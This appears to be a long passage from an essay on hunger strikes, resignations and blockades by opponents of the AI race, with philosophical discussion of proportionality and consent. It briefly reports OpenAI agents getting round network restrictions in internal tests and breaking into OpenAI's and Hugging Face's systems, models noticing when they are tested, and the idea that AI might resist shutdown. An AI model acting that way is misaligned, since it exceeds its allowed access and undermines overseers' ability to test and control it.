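Half of the conditions on Callender's list could be met without Anthropic or any government giving way. These conditions let him stop without admitting defeat, which Reichstadter could not do after announcing an indefinite fast. They also mean that the end of the strike will not show that it worked, since Callender might go home because he has found a better use for his time, without any concession from Anthropic.

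The demands on the company are very unequal. Eighty per cent of the money from the share sale alone would be about $65 billion, an absurd amount to spend on lobbying for one treaty. No board that answers to shareholders would agree to that while also shutting down the company's research. The treaty is Callender's answer to the worry that rivals would carry on. Tom's Hardware doubts that it would work, because training a model requires only a data centre with the right hardware and is hard to detect.

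The warning is the realistic demand. Callender wants it to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Callender also wants it to say how long researchers have been discussing human extinction and to direct users to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into a site where developers share AI models. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on another website's account, says about 250 million people would see the warning.

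Anthropic would find it awkward to call such a warning false, because it told investors about existential risks in its prospectus. But far more people would read a label saying the product might kill them than read 90 pages of risks in a prospectus, and some customers would presumably move to a competitor without one. Callender may have thought of this, because he plans to make the same demand of OpenAI if Anthropic gives in. By itself, though, neither the warning nor the meeting Reichstadter wanted would slow the research.

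In an update on his third day, Callender said he could go without food for 40 days or more, ten days longer than Reichstadter managed. Tom's Hardware quotes him directly as saying this would be bad press for Anthropic. InternetUA reports nearly the opposite, that he hoped to avoid a longer strike to spare the company, but the direct quotation is better evidence. He also asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and request a special session of the legislature on recursive self-improvement, so Anthropic was not his only target.

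Davis reports that a second protester started on day two of Callender's fast, and TechSpot names a Sky Parker who planned to fast for four days. These are probably the same person, in which case that fast was due to end around 27 November. On Thanksgiving, Callender's fourth day, several others sat down with him at a table laid with empty plates. The scene made a good photograph, though missing one dinner is a very small sacrifice compared with his.

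Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. Callender says he talked to several of its employees, and to people he took to be from the investment firm a16z, and that they were sympathetic. He is the only source for this account, which InternetUA reported, and the people he spoke to may just have been polite. On 2 December, when Pho reported that Callender was on his tenth day, none of the conditions for ending the strike had been met. If he continues, day 40 will be New Year's Day.

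### Why credit is hard to assign

Companies and governments did more about AI danger in 2026 than they had the year before, but it is hard to tell how much the hunger strikes contributed, because much bigger events in the same months would have moved opinion without them. In July, OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions during internal tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Albeu presents the November march in London as following from incidents of this kind. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and the Los Angeles Times dates the surge in public anxiety from then. OpenAI also disclosed six cases that month of what it called unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

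These events explain the political responses better than the fasts do. In the autumn President Trump and executives from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation by the companies. Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on safeguards, including a "kill switch" in case people lose control of AI. The Los Angeles Times had reported both steps by 8 October, more than six weeks before Callender stopped eating. If Newsom now went further and restricted recursive self-improvement, he would meet one of Callender's conditions, but he would be continuing a policy he began before the strike.

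The same events may also have produced the strike. Callender cites the Hugging Face incident in his warning, and he sat down outside Anthropic in the week after the share sale. If Anthropic adds a risk notice to its products in January, the incident and the prospectus might have led Callender to strike and the company's lawyers towards a notice, without either affecting the other. But because the notice would appear during the hunger strike, it would look like a result of it.

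It would be easier to tell whether a protest influenced a company if the protester's demand were unusual. If Anthropic printed a warning under the exact heading "AI might kill everyone", it would be hard to explain without Callender's protest, because no regulator or public relations department would come up with those words. A general call for caution could have almost any cause. Trazzi's conditional pause is specific enough to recognise, but many other people have proposed it, so a chief executive proposing it would not show that he got the idea from Trazzi.

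Influence through employees is even harder to trace. Coxon's resignation is roughly what Trazzi hoped for when he defended the choice to protest outside Anthropic. But Coxon publicly cited the companies' recklessness as the reason, and thousands of people walk past a protest without quitting their jobs. Seeing a man go hungry outside may have made some employees more willing to speak up when their own worries grew. Only testimony from those employees could establish this, and Trazzi's report of unnamed supporters at DeepMind is not enough.

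The fasts may still have contributed slightly to a change of policy, but nobody could distinguish their effect from that of other events in 2026.

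## Resignation, forfeited pay and arrest as costs protesters accept

Besides fasting, people who object to the AI race have quit their jobs, given up shares and been arrested. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a far bigger response than any of the fasts, though it did not harm his health or land him in jail.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, started at OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he specialised at OpenAI in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A friend once tried to talk him out of that work because it might endanger the world, but he stayed. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" with the usual worries.

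When Coxon left Anthropic, he posted on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had passed 115 million views by 9 September (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). Coxon left after four months, and employees' shares begin to vest, or become theirs to keep, after six. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation, in response to a common suspicion that AI researchers talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

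According to Mills's headline, Coxon gave up his equity, but he left two months before he would have received any. It is unclear how much he would have received, though after Anthropic's record share sale that November, even a small grant might have been worth a great deal. He also kept his shares in OpenAI, which should lose value if governments take his advice and slow AI development, so his warning went against that financial interest too. Bad publicity for Anthropic could help OpenAI, its main rival, but Coxon accused both companies.

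Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its promises. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely notice when researchers are testing them. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he gave away no secrets and, in his view, only said publicly what researchers say privately. But he could report that his own colleagues thought AI might kill everyone, which gave his warning an authority that an outsider like Reichstadter, protesting on the pavement, did not have.

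Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that one of those people, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended. Because he still worked there, the claim was harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance.

Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own and then asked friends and AI safety campaigners for advice. Hindustan Times reports that they quickly spread his statements. He could easily have decided on his own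 and still had organised help with the publicity.

The timing also helped, because Coxon resigned weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since Callender began his fast after the same incidents and got modest press coverage. Coxon's job probably mattered more, and luck may have mattered too. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British maths olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety staff in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He later wrote that "we may not survive this", but he is little known outside the field.

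### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo probably took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He had worked on governance there and no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and threatened in its paperwork to take vested shares from those who refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times later put his stake at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up most of his family's wealth.

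In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

He gave up his salary but in the end kept the $1.7 million. He still took a substantial risk, because when he refused he had good reason to think he had lost the money. A hunger striker who is prepared to fast for a month also takes a substantial risk, even if a meeting comes on the second day.

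OpenAI's retreat is the clearest concession any of these protesters won, and it did nothing to slow AI development. The company gave up almost nothing by dropping the clause, and would have looked terrible defending it. Kokotajlo gained the freedom to criticise his former employer, and he has used it a lot. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that he now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, and has testified before Congress. Coxon said he took note when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI, though he didn't resign from an AI company himself until more than two years later.

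### The chained doors at OpenAI

Members of Stop AI risked arrest. On 22 February 2025, KQED reports, Reichstadter locked OpenAI's front doors in San Francisco with a steel chain. He then sat down in front of them with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a local college for more than 40 years. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

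KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that Stop AI had announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest, and that police arrested three for trespassing. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have kept many people from working, though it did take up police time. The group had also blocked the same doors other times since the previous October, and the defendants readily admitted that they had prevented OpenAI from doing business.

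After a judge barred him from OpenAI's premises, Reichstadter announced on X that he would go on protesting against the company. Police arrested him on 4 December 2025, two months after his fast, for allegedly breaching the order. KQED found that he was still in the county jail the next day, held without bond.

Kaufmyn's co-defendant Sam Kirchner missed a court hearing on 21 November, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices that day because of threats that the authorities believed came from him. Stop AI said he had assaulted a fellow member, and he left the group. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

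Kaufmyn therefore faced the jury alone. She pleaded not guilty and relied on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. Her side had also subpoenaed Altman, but a court threw out the subpoena. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge then dismissed the interference count because of concerns about free speech.

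The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail and required her to serve seven. She also had to pay fines or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* describes her as probably the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest. That is true only of jail sentences, since Reichstadter had already spent at least a night in jail. Morgan found him still awaiting trial in February 2026. Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. It is unclear how the charges against the two men ended.

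On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stop AI tried the tactic again. Kokotajlo and other former employees of the AI companies had spoken at a separate rally outside Anthropic that morning. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance while Reichstadter spoke through a megaphone. KTVU reported that police arrested four of them and, citing police, that the four were taken to a station and issued citations. A citation orders someone to appear in court, so any penalty from a court was still to come. The building's owner had asked for the arrests, so Anthropic may not have had to make any decision about them.

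### Accepting the penalty

Going to jail for a cause has a respectable tradition. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law must do it openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. He thought that a person who went to prison to rouse the community's conscience showed the highest respect for law. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He similarly thought that protesters who accept the legal consequences show they are still loyal to the legal system as a whole, which helps convince the majority that they are sincere.

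Kaufmyn comes close to this ideal. She acted in the open, told a reporter before the trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences", turned up to court and reported to jail on the appointed day. Her not-guilty plea is compatible with the ideal, even though a successful necessity defence would have spared her any punishment. King and Rawls ask protesters to submit to the law's judgment, and someone can do that while arguing that the law is on her side. The defendants also said openly that they wanted a trial to publicise the danger.

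NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher, as saying that Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Krueger founded a non-profit with loose ties to Stop AI, so he is hardly neutral. The cases also differ, because Parks broke the segregation rules she objected to, while Kaufmyn presumably does not object to trespass law. Rawls allowed protesters to break a law they don't object to, since they often cannot break the law or policy they oppose. Opponents of superintelligence are in that position, because no law requires anyone to build it.

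A harder problem is that the blockade has already burdened other people by the time the protester is punished. Kaufmyn's week in jail did not make up for the Saturday the police lost, and on a working day it would not have compensated an employee who couldn't get in. None of these people agreed to bear that burden. Accepting punishment is a good answer to the complaint that protesters put themselves above the law, but it does nothing for third parties. Rawls himself warned that protesters who interfere with other people's civil liberties tend to obscure the point of their disobedience.

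Reichstadter, who fasted on the pavement outside Anthropic, had no penalty to accept and imposed much less on passers-by than the blockaders did. The blockaders wanted to stop the work inside as well as draw an audience. The police had offered them a pavement a few feet away, which would probably have been enough for an audience, but they could not have stopped the work from there.

### What each tactic costs and whom it presses

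| Tactic | Who pays | Can the protester recover the loss? | Inside knowledge | Pressure on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike (Reichstadter, Callender) | Mainly the striker | Usually, if the striker stops in time | None | Bad publicity, and the fear that someone will die outside |
| Resignation (Coxon) | The employee; the employer must also replace him | He can find other work, but not get the shares | Recent work at two leading AI companies | Damaging testimony, and the risk that colleagues follow |
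| Refusing an exit agreement (Kokotajlo) | The departing employee | He kept his shares | About two years at OpenAI | A critic whom the company cannot silence |
| Blockade and arrest (Kaufmyn) | The protester, the police and anyone who needs the door | Jail ends, but a criminal record can last | None | A blocked door until the police arrive, then perhaps a trial |

These losses are all less final than self-immolation, and protesters can predict some of them better than others. Coxon knew exactly when his shares would have vested. Kaufmyn could choose to risk arrest, but prosecutors and a judge determined the punishment. The same sentence would also have harmed a 25-year-old engineer more than it harmed a retired teacher, since a young person with a criminal record may struggle to find work or get a visa.

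The tactics also differ in who can use them. Only a few thousand people can resign from a leading AI company, while almost anybody can stop eating or sit in front of a door. Outsiders, who can't resign themselves, sometimes ask employees to quit, as Africanews reported of the marchers in September 2026. This is no longer protest at the protester's own expense, because marchers who give up an afternoon are asking employees to give up a career.

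Companies can end some of these pressures much more easily than others. They can end a blockade within hours by calling the police. They can also wait for a hunger striker to give up, and Reichstadter said that he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". Waiting does not work against a former employee, who can keep speaking out for years while giving up little more. Kokotajlo was still speaking out, outside Anthropic, two and a half years after he left OpenAI.

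## Whether harm to oneself counts in proportionality

Guido Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic, and nearly all of the harm was to himself. He needed to justify that harm only if harm to oneself counts like any other harm. Either way, he needed to justify worrying his family, taking some of other people's time and taking up space on the pavement with a chair.

Philosophers have written a lot about proportionality in war and self-defence, but much less about people who hurt themselves to make a political point. Greenwood-Reeves (2024), in *On a knife's edge*, suggests that this is partly because such protests are uncommon and rarely reach the courts. Most of the arguments about whether self-harm counts in proportionality therefore come from writing about criminal law and war.

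### The argument from consent

The argument for leaving the striker's own harm out has three steps:

1. Proportionality protects people from harms that they did not accept.
2. A hunger striker accepts the harm to himself.
3. His own harm therefore drops out of the sum, and only the harm to other people has to be proportionate to the good that the fast is likely to do.

The argument that harm to oneself doesn't count draws on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "nobody wrongs a person who consents". The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the maxim its best-known modern defence in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, a four-volume work of the 1980s. He pointed out that "harm" can mean either a setback to someone's interests or a wrong against them. A woman who donates a kidney suffers a setback, but the surgeon who removes it does not wrong her. Feinberg thought that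 when legislators forbid something because it harms others, they should count only setbacks that are also wrongs. A hunger striker's setback is serious, but it would not count by this test because nobody has wronged him.

Feinberg was asking what the state may forbid, which doesn't settle what a protester ought to weigh. That depends on what proportionality is for. If it exists to protect people who could fairly complain about a protest, the striker's hunger doesn't count, because he has no such complaint. But his hunger does count if the purpose is to ensure that a protest does more good than harm overall, since a month of hunger is bad whoever suffers it. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka (2005) rejects a view of war that adds everything up in this way, because it would let a government count an economic boom as part of the case for killing people. He objects only to the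 goods that the view includes, however, and thinks that nearly every sort of harm should still count.

I think the more natural purpose of proportionality in protest is to protect people who could complain. People ask marathon organisers to justify closing the road, but they don't ask a runner to show that the race does enough good to justify her blisters.

Delmas comes close to the consent argument in *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2023). She says that from a liberal standpoint people have dominion over their own bodies, so they may fast for any reason unless they are mentally incompetent. She also considers deliberately starving oneself to be violent, though self-directed. Greenwood-Reeves defines violent protest more narrowly, as unlawful force against third parties or their property. The two writers disagree more about the word "violent" than about the act, since Delmas can call a fast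 violent and still think that the striker is free to do it.

Consent matters only if it is voluntary enough, and Feinberg held that the standard should rise with the danger and with how hard the harm is to undo. Anybody can fast for three days without having to justify it. A decision to fast until death requires a clear head, accurate information and no pressure from fellow strikers. Voluntariness is harder to establish in open-ended fasts, because strikers don't know how long the fast they agree to will last, and starvation may cloud their judgment later. The World Medical Association recommends asking strikers every day whether they want to continue, partly to check that they still consent.

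### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much difference it makes to leave out the striker's own harm. Suppose that a blockade and a fast would each certainly succeed, and that success would be worth 100,000 hours of people's time if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. The blockade takes 1,200 hours from other people, mostly because employees can't get to their desks, so its expected benefit equals the time lost if there is a 1.2 per cent chance that the danger is real. The fast lasts 30 days and takes 60 hours from other people, so a chance of only 0.06 per cent is enough for its expected benefit to equal the time lost. If the striker's own 720 hours count too, the total is 780 hours and the chance has to be 0.78 per cent.

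To be consistent, we should also count the blockaders' own time, say 100 hours in total at the door and in custody.

| Protest | Cost to others | Cost to the protesters | Probability needed if only others count | Probability needed if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 1,200 hours | 100 hours | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 30-day fast | 60 hours | 720 hours | 0.06% | 0.78% |

The fast needs a lower probability either way if both protests are certain to succeed, but in reality a fast might be much less likely to work. If only other people's hours count, the fast still needs a lower probability than the blockade unless it is more than 20 times less likely to succeed. If everyone's hours count, it needs a higher one if its chance of success is below 60 per cent of the blockade's. These ratios stay the same however large the stakes are. When the feared harm is human extinction, both protests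 may easily be proportionate, and harm to the striker then matters mainly for choosing between them.

Hours are a crude measure. An hour of hunger is worse than an hour stuck outside an office, although the striker is asleep for some of the fast. The comparison also leaves out the risk of death, which matters more. A 30-year-old with 50 years to live has about 438,000 hours left. If a fast carried a 1 per cent chance of killing him, again an invented figure, he would lose 4,380 hours on average. Including those hours raises the probability required for the fast to be proportionate from 0.78 to about 5.2 per cent, roughly four times the probability required for the blockade. So the case for a potentially fatal fast depends heavily on whether the striker's own harm counts.

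Protesters may also overestimate the danger. Suppose they believe there is a 10 per cent chance that it is real, but the best evidence supports only 0.5 per cent. Success is then worth 500 hours on average. The blockaders have taken 1,200 hours from other people, which is more than the expected benefit. The faster has taken only 60, so other people still gain on average. His fast looks like a mistake only if we include his own 720 hours, and in that case he bears most of the loss himself.

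A hunger striker risks mainly his own welfare on his own estimate of the danger, so he is the right person to decide whether to take that risk, even though it may be a terrible decision. A blockader risks other people's welfare on his estimate, and many of them would reject that estimate if he asked them. Hurka distinguishes judging a war by its actual effects from judging it by its likely effects on the evidence available at the time. The blockader's sincerity doesn't do much to justify his protest, because his confidence in his estimate is not evidence for it.

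### Volunteers in war

Governments face a similar problem when they send volunteers to fight. Hurka returns to it in his chapter *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), where he imagines a war that would prevent terrorists from killing 10,000 civilians but would kill 15,000 of the country's own soldiers. He expects most people to say the war is permissible. If they are right, and nothing else is at stake, a soldier's death counts at most two-thirds as much as a civilian's.

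Hurka's explanation is that volunteers gave up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers in a war, much as boxers agree to be punched. He still thinks their deaths count for something, because their government owes them concern as citizens and may have promised when they enlisted to protect them. In the earlier article, he also lists soldiers' pain among the harms that can make a war disproportionate.

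This supports discounting the hunger striker's own harm, but not ignoring it. The discount should probably be larger than for a soldier, because someone else decides which soldiers to send into danger, while Reichstadter decided each morning whether to go on. If each of the striker's 720 hours counted a tenth as much as anyone else's, the fast in the example would need a probability of about 0.13 per cent to be proportionate.

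Hurka gives even less weight to the deaths of some other people who put themselves in danger. He says suicide bombers' own deaths do not count at all against a war that provokes their attacks. The deaths of civilians who volunteer as human shields around a military target do count, though for less than other civilians' deaths, so an army that can choose between two equally useful targets should attack the one without shields. These deaths count for less partly because the people have done something wrong. A man who sits on a pavement without eating hasn't, so the soldier is the better comparison for him.

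The discount may also depend on how free the choice was. *Proportionality and Necessity* contrasts a hard line, on which conscripts' deaths count as little as volunteers', with a softer one, on which they count for more, as do the deaths of people who enlisted because their government lied to them or because they had no decent alternative. The strikers outside Anthropic and DeepMind could go home whenever they liked, so they resemble full volunteers. A man who fasted because somebody had convinced him, on bad evidence, that extinction was a year away would be more like the soldier who enlisted because of a lie.

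The softer line has an odd result for migrants who fast for residence permits. Because they have few alternatives, their consent is less free, and their suffering therefore counts more heavily against their protest than Reichstadter's does against his. This is offset by the necessity test, which they meet more easily because they have fewer other things to try.

Hurka is stricter about which benefits count in proportionality than about which harms do. He says a war cannot become more justified because bored soldiers would enjoy the fighting. Reichstadter said he could not live with himself if he did nothing, and the fast may well have eased his conscience. By the same reasoning, that relief can't help justify whatever harm the fast did to other people.

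### What other people pay

A striker's consent removes at most the harm to the striker, so the 60 hours in the example need a closer look. The striker's children have the strongest claim to have their harm counted, because they can't consent to a parent's fast and they depend on the parent in a way that passers-by do not. Reichstadter, who has two children, gave their future as one of his reasons for fasting. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't mean they consented. If a striker dies, the consent argument excludes the years of life he loses, but the years his children spend without him still count as harm.

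It is less clear how much the distress of adult relatives should count. If it counted in full, a mother's anxiety could make it wrong for her adult son to climb mountains or join the navy. Most people think he should take her feelings into account but may do these things anyway. Much the same seems true of a hunger strike, as long as nobody relies on the striker for money or care.

Doctors and nurses may have agreed to help. Trazzi, for example, wrote on LessWrong that some medics at King's Cross were willing to step in quickly if anything extreme happened. But helping can still be a lot of work. Delmas lists what medical ethicists recommend for prison hunger strikes, including independent doctors, second opinions on mental competence, close monitoring of weight, and written instructions in case the patient can no longer decide. Giving a striker on the street the same care could easily take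 60 hours of a doctor's time. Hospital staff who treat him after a collapse never volunteered. The nightmares among the volunteers in Brussels suggest that helping can do worse harm than taking up time.

A hunger strike also burdens staff at the target company. A receptionist or security guard has no say over which models Anthropic trains, but would have to walk past a starving man twice a day and might find him unconscious. Managers have a weaker complaint, because the protest is about their decisions.

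AJ+'s *Starving for Justice* quotes a speaker named Shah as saying that hunger strikes "don't cause material harm to an adversary" but begin to push responsibility for the striker's self-destruction onto the authorities. This conflicts less with the consent argument than it seems to. If the striker's harm is his own business, it is hard to see why Amodei should feel responsible for it, but *Proportionality and Necessity* points out that one person's full responsibility need not reduce another's. A striker can be fully responsible for not eating while an executive is fully responsible for ignoring a reasonable request. That reply works only if the request is reasonable, so the striker still has to defend it.

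Strikers most easily overlook the harm to people who imitate them. A LessWrong commenter who spoke to Trazzi before his strike said part of Trazzi's thinking was that others might join if he went first. Sheremet did join. Another commenter objected that a striker who isn't willing to die may draw in people who are, and so expose them to more danger than he accepts himself.

If the imitators choose freely, the consent argument covers them too. But somebody who starts a public fast can't choose who copies it. Suppose the fast in the example inspires a second, identical one that adds nothing to the chance of success. If the second striker consents, the two fasts take 120 hours from other people and need a 0.12 per cent chance of success. If he is in no state to consent, his own 720 hours also count, and the figure rises to 0.84 per cent. That is more than the 0.78 per cent that the original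 fast needed when the striker's own hours were included, so a single vulnerable imitator would cancel the advantage of leaving those hours out.

### Duties to oneself

Some philosophers would object to a fast even if it harmed nobody else, because they think people have duties to themselves. Immanuel Kant held that someone who kills or maims himself violates such a duty by treating his own person as a mere tool.

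The usual reply is that nobody can be bound by a duty they can cancel. If Anna owes Ben ten pounds, Ben can let her off. If Anna owes something to herself, she can let herself off whenever she likes, so she was never really bound. Marcus Singer made this argument in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). Kant had already noticed the puzzle and answered, roughly, that people are bound by the humanity in them, which they have no right to give up. Readers who don't already share his view of humanity will probably find Singer more convincing.

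Kant was unsure about sacrifice for a cause. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he asks, without answering, whether a man who goes to certain death to save his country has murdered himself, and whether martyrdom for the good of all humanity is heroic. A man who starves himself to prevent human extinction would say he is making this kind of sacrifice.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit offers a more modern version of the worry, suggesting that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. Shadrach was 24 when he fasted. If he had permanently damaged his health, he would have had to live with the damage at 60, when he might no longer have agreed with his decision. This suggests treating lasting injury differently from a month of hunger without lasting effects, because the young man who consents to the hunger is also the one who feels it.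 It doesn't rule out every risk, since dancers and miners also trade future health for something they want now.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Mikhail Samin started a LessWrong thread about the strikes in September 2025, while they were still going on. He wrote that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started, because the strikes would not work. He added that the movement did not need martyrs and that the strikers' lives were part of what it was fighting for. Much of the thread is about tactics, including whether a fast is an empty threat if the striker won't die and whether it persuades anyone. But Samin had also begged people not to risk their lives, which started an argument about whether it is permissible to do so.

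One commenter replied that he was willing to die to reduce the risk of extinction by a fairly small percentage. He accepted that rules against risking other people's lives without their consent are important, but thought they mostly don't apply to risking one's own. He gave the example of medical ethics, which often treats researchers who experiment on themselves as a special case.

Another commenter disagreed. He thought we need moral rules wherever people's calculations have repeatedly gone wrong in the same direction, and that enough people have uselessly martyred themselves to justify a rule against sacrificing one's own life, though he didn't want a law against it. He worried that suicidal people, instead of getting help, would persuade themselves that their deaths would save the world.

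The two commenters were talking about different kinds of rule. A rule that protects people from each other stops applying when only the rule-breaker is at risk, because he can waive its protection. But a rule that protects people from their own bad reasoning still applies, because bad reasoning about one's own death is what it guards against. The second commenter can therefore accept the consent argument and still be right.

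Whether he is right depends on how often such sacrifices are useless, which neither commenter tried to count. Another commenter mentioned Thich Quang Duc, a Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963 to protest the government's persecution of Buddhists. Photographs of his death appeared on front pages around the world, and within months the United States had backed a coup against the government. Michael Biggs has identified more than 500 protest self-immolations over four decades, and Quang Duc's example seems to have influenced most of them. More than 200 people in India burned themselves over a plan to reserve university places for lower castes. Few of these deaths are famous. People remember the martyr who seems to have changed history, which probably makes martyrdom look more effective than it is.

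Calculation is also a poor guide when the stakes are this high. With 8 billion people alive, giving up one life saves one life in expectation if it reduces the probability of extinction by one in 8 billion. Nobody can estimate the effect of a protest that finely, so a would-be martyr can nearly always arrive at an estimate that justifies the sacrifice. It therefore seems wiser to follow the rule than to calculate when a sacrifice can't be undone.

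It applies much less to the fasts that took place. Shadrach had promised not to starve himself to death, Sheremet had set a limit of three weeks, and Callender's list of conditions includes health limits. Trazzi told Samin that he thought the London strike was relatively safe, though he was happy to be proved wrong. Only Reichstadter's indefinite fast came close to what the second commenter wanted to forbid, and he also ended it.

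Samin took a position between the two. He said he too would give up his life for a small chance of preventing disaster, but that most people who think they face this choice are mistaken. He wanted the community to assume that a would-be martyr has miscalculated, especially if people who share the martyr's values disagree. Quang Duc might have passed that test, since his fellow monks discussed the plan and gave it their blessing, and one who had lived with him described him as calm and lucid. When a commenter urged people to show solidarity with the strikers instead of criticising them, Samin answered that a community that stays silent out of respect for a sacrifice will get more needless sacrifices.

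### Necessity and success

A useless fast is still useless if the protester consents to it. If the fast in the example had no chance of working, even the 60 hours it took from other people would be excessive.

Samin's criticism is strongest here. He argued that the companies would never all stop unless the American government made them, so Hassabis's promise would never take effect. He asked why Trazzi did not ask Hassabis to call on the government to stop everyone. That demand would have required no more hunger, and he thought it would have done more good. Another commenter defended the original request because it was so easy to grant, which would have made it a publicity victory for the campaign. The strikers' willingness to suffer has no bearing on this disagreement, which is about politics.

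Samin also said that the strikers could help more if they ate and slept well. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't make the fast disproportionate. Hurka argues that we should compare a war with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permissible. Otherwise, a war would be harder to justify for a country that would have spent the money on its poor than for one that would have spent it on tax cuts for the rich. Likewise, a volunteer who gives up useful work to fast should not face a stricter test than someone who would have spent September watching television.

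Necessity causes more trouble for the consent argument. Suppose a week's fast would win as much publicity as a month's. This is plausible, since Trazzi reported two articles in Business Insider and three further interviews within his first few days. The last three weeks of hunger would then achieve nothing. If the striker's own harm doesn't count, and those weeks harm nobody else, there is no objection to them. Yet any friend of his would tell him to eat, so this conclusion can't be right.

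One could say that the striker's harm to himself counts for necessity but not for proportionality. This is hard on Hurka's account, because the necessity test compares the results of the proportionality calculation for each alternative. It is easier to give the striker's harm a small weight in both tests, as Hurka does with the human shields. A month's fast could then still be proportionate to a modest chance of preventing a disaster, but the striker would have to stop after a week if that would be just as effective.

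## Whether a hunger strike coerces its target

### The fast of 1932

In September 1932 Mohandas Gandhi, the leader of India's independence movement, stopped eating in a British prison to make the government withdraw a voting scheme for people whom higher-caste Hindus treated as untouchable. Officials called them the Depressed Classes, and many of their descendants call themselves Dalits. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had announced the scheme a month earlier. It would give them two votes, one in the general constituencies with everybody else and one for special seats that only they could fill, which would last 20 years at most.

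B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer from an untouchable caste, had campaigned for separate elections. People's Archive of Rural India's *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar (Vol. 9)* says he thought his people needed legal safeguards before they could hope for liberty and equal opportunity. Gandhi wanted to end untouchability through social reform and feared that separate elections would tear Hinduism apart.

Ambedkar's *Gandhi and His Fast* reprints the letters that came before the fast. In March, Gandhi warned the Secretary of State for India, Sir Samuel Hoare, that he would fast to death if the government created separate electorates. Hoare replied that the government would decide purely on the merits. The day after MacDonald's announcement, Gandhi wrote that he would take only water, with or without salt and soda, from noon on 20 September. He would stop if the government revised its decision "of its own motion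 or under pressure of public opinion". He also asked officials to publish his letters because he wanted to influence public opinion.

Gandhi addressed his demand to MacDonald, but the pressure fell on Ambedkar. The government had said from the start that it would change the scheme only if the affected communities agreed on an alternative, so Gandhi's supporters needed Ambedkar's consent to save Gandhi's life. The News Minute's *The price of Poona Pact* reports that Gandhi's followers in the Congress party blamed Ambedkar for Gandhi's condition and said Ambedkar would be responsible for the consequences if Gandhi died. Ambedkar had already warned publicly that the fast would lead to terrorism against the Depressed Classes. Within days he gave up the separate electorate in the Poona Pact, which EBSCO dates to 24 September.

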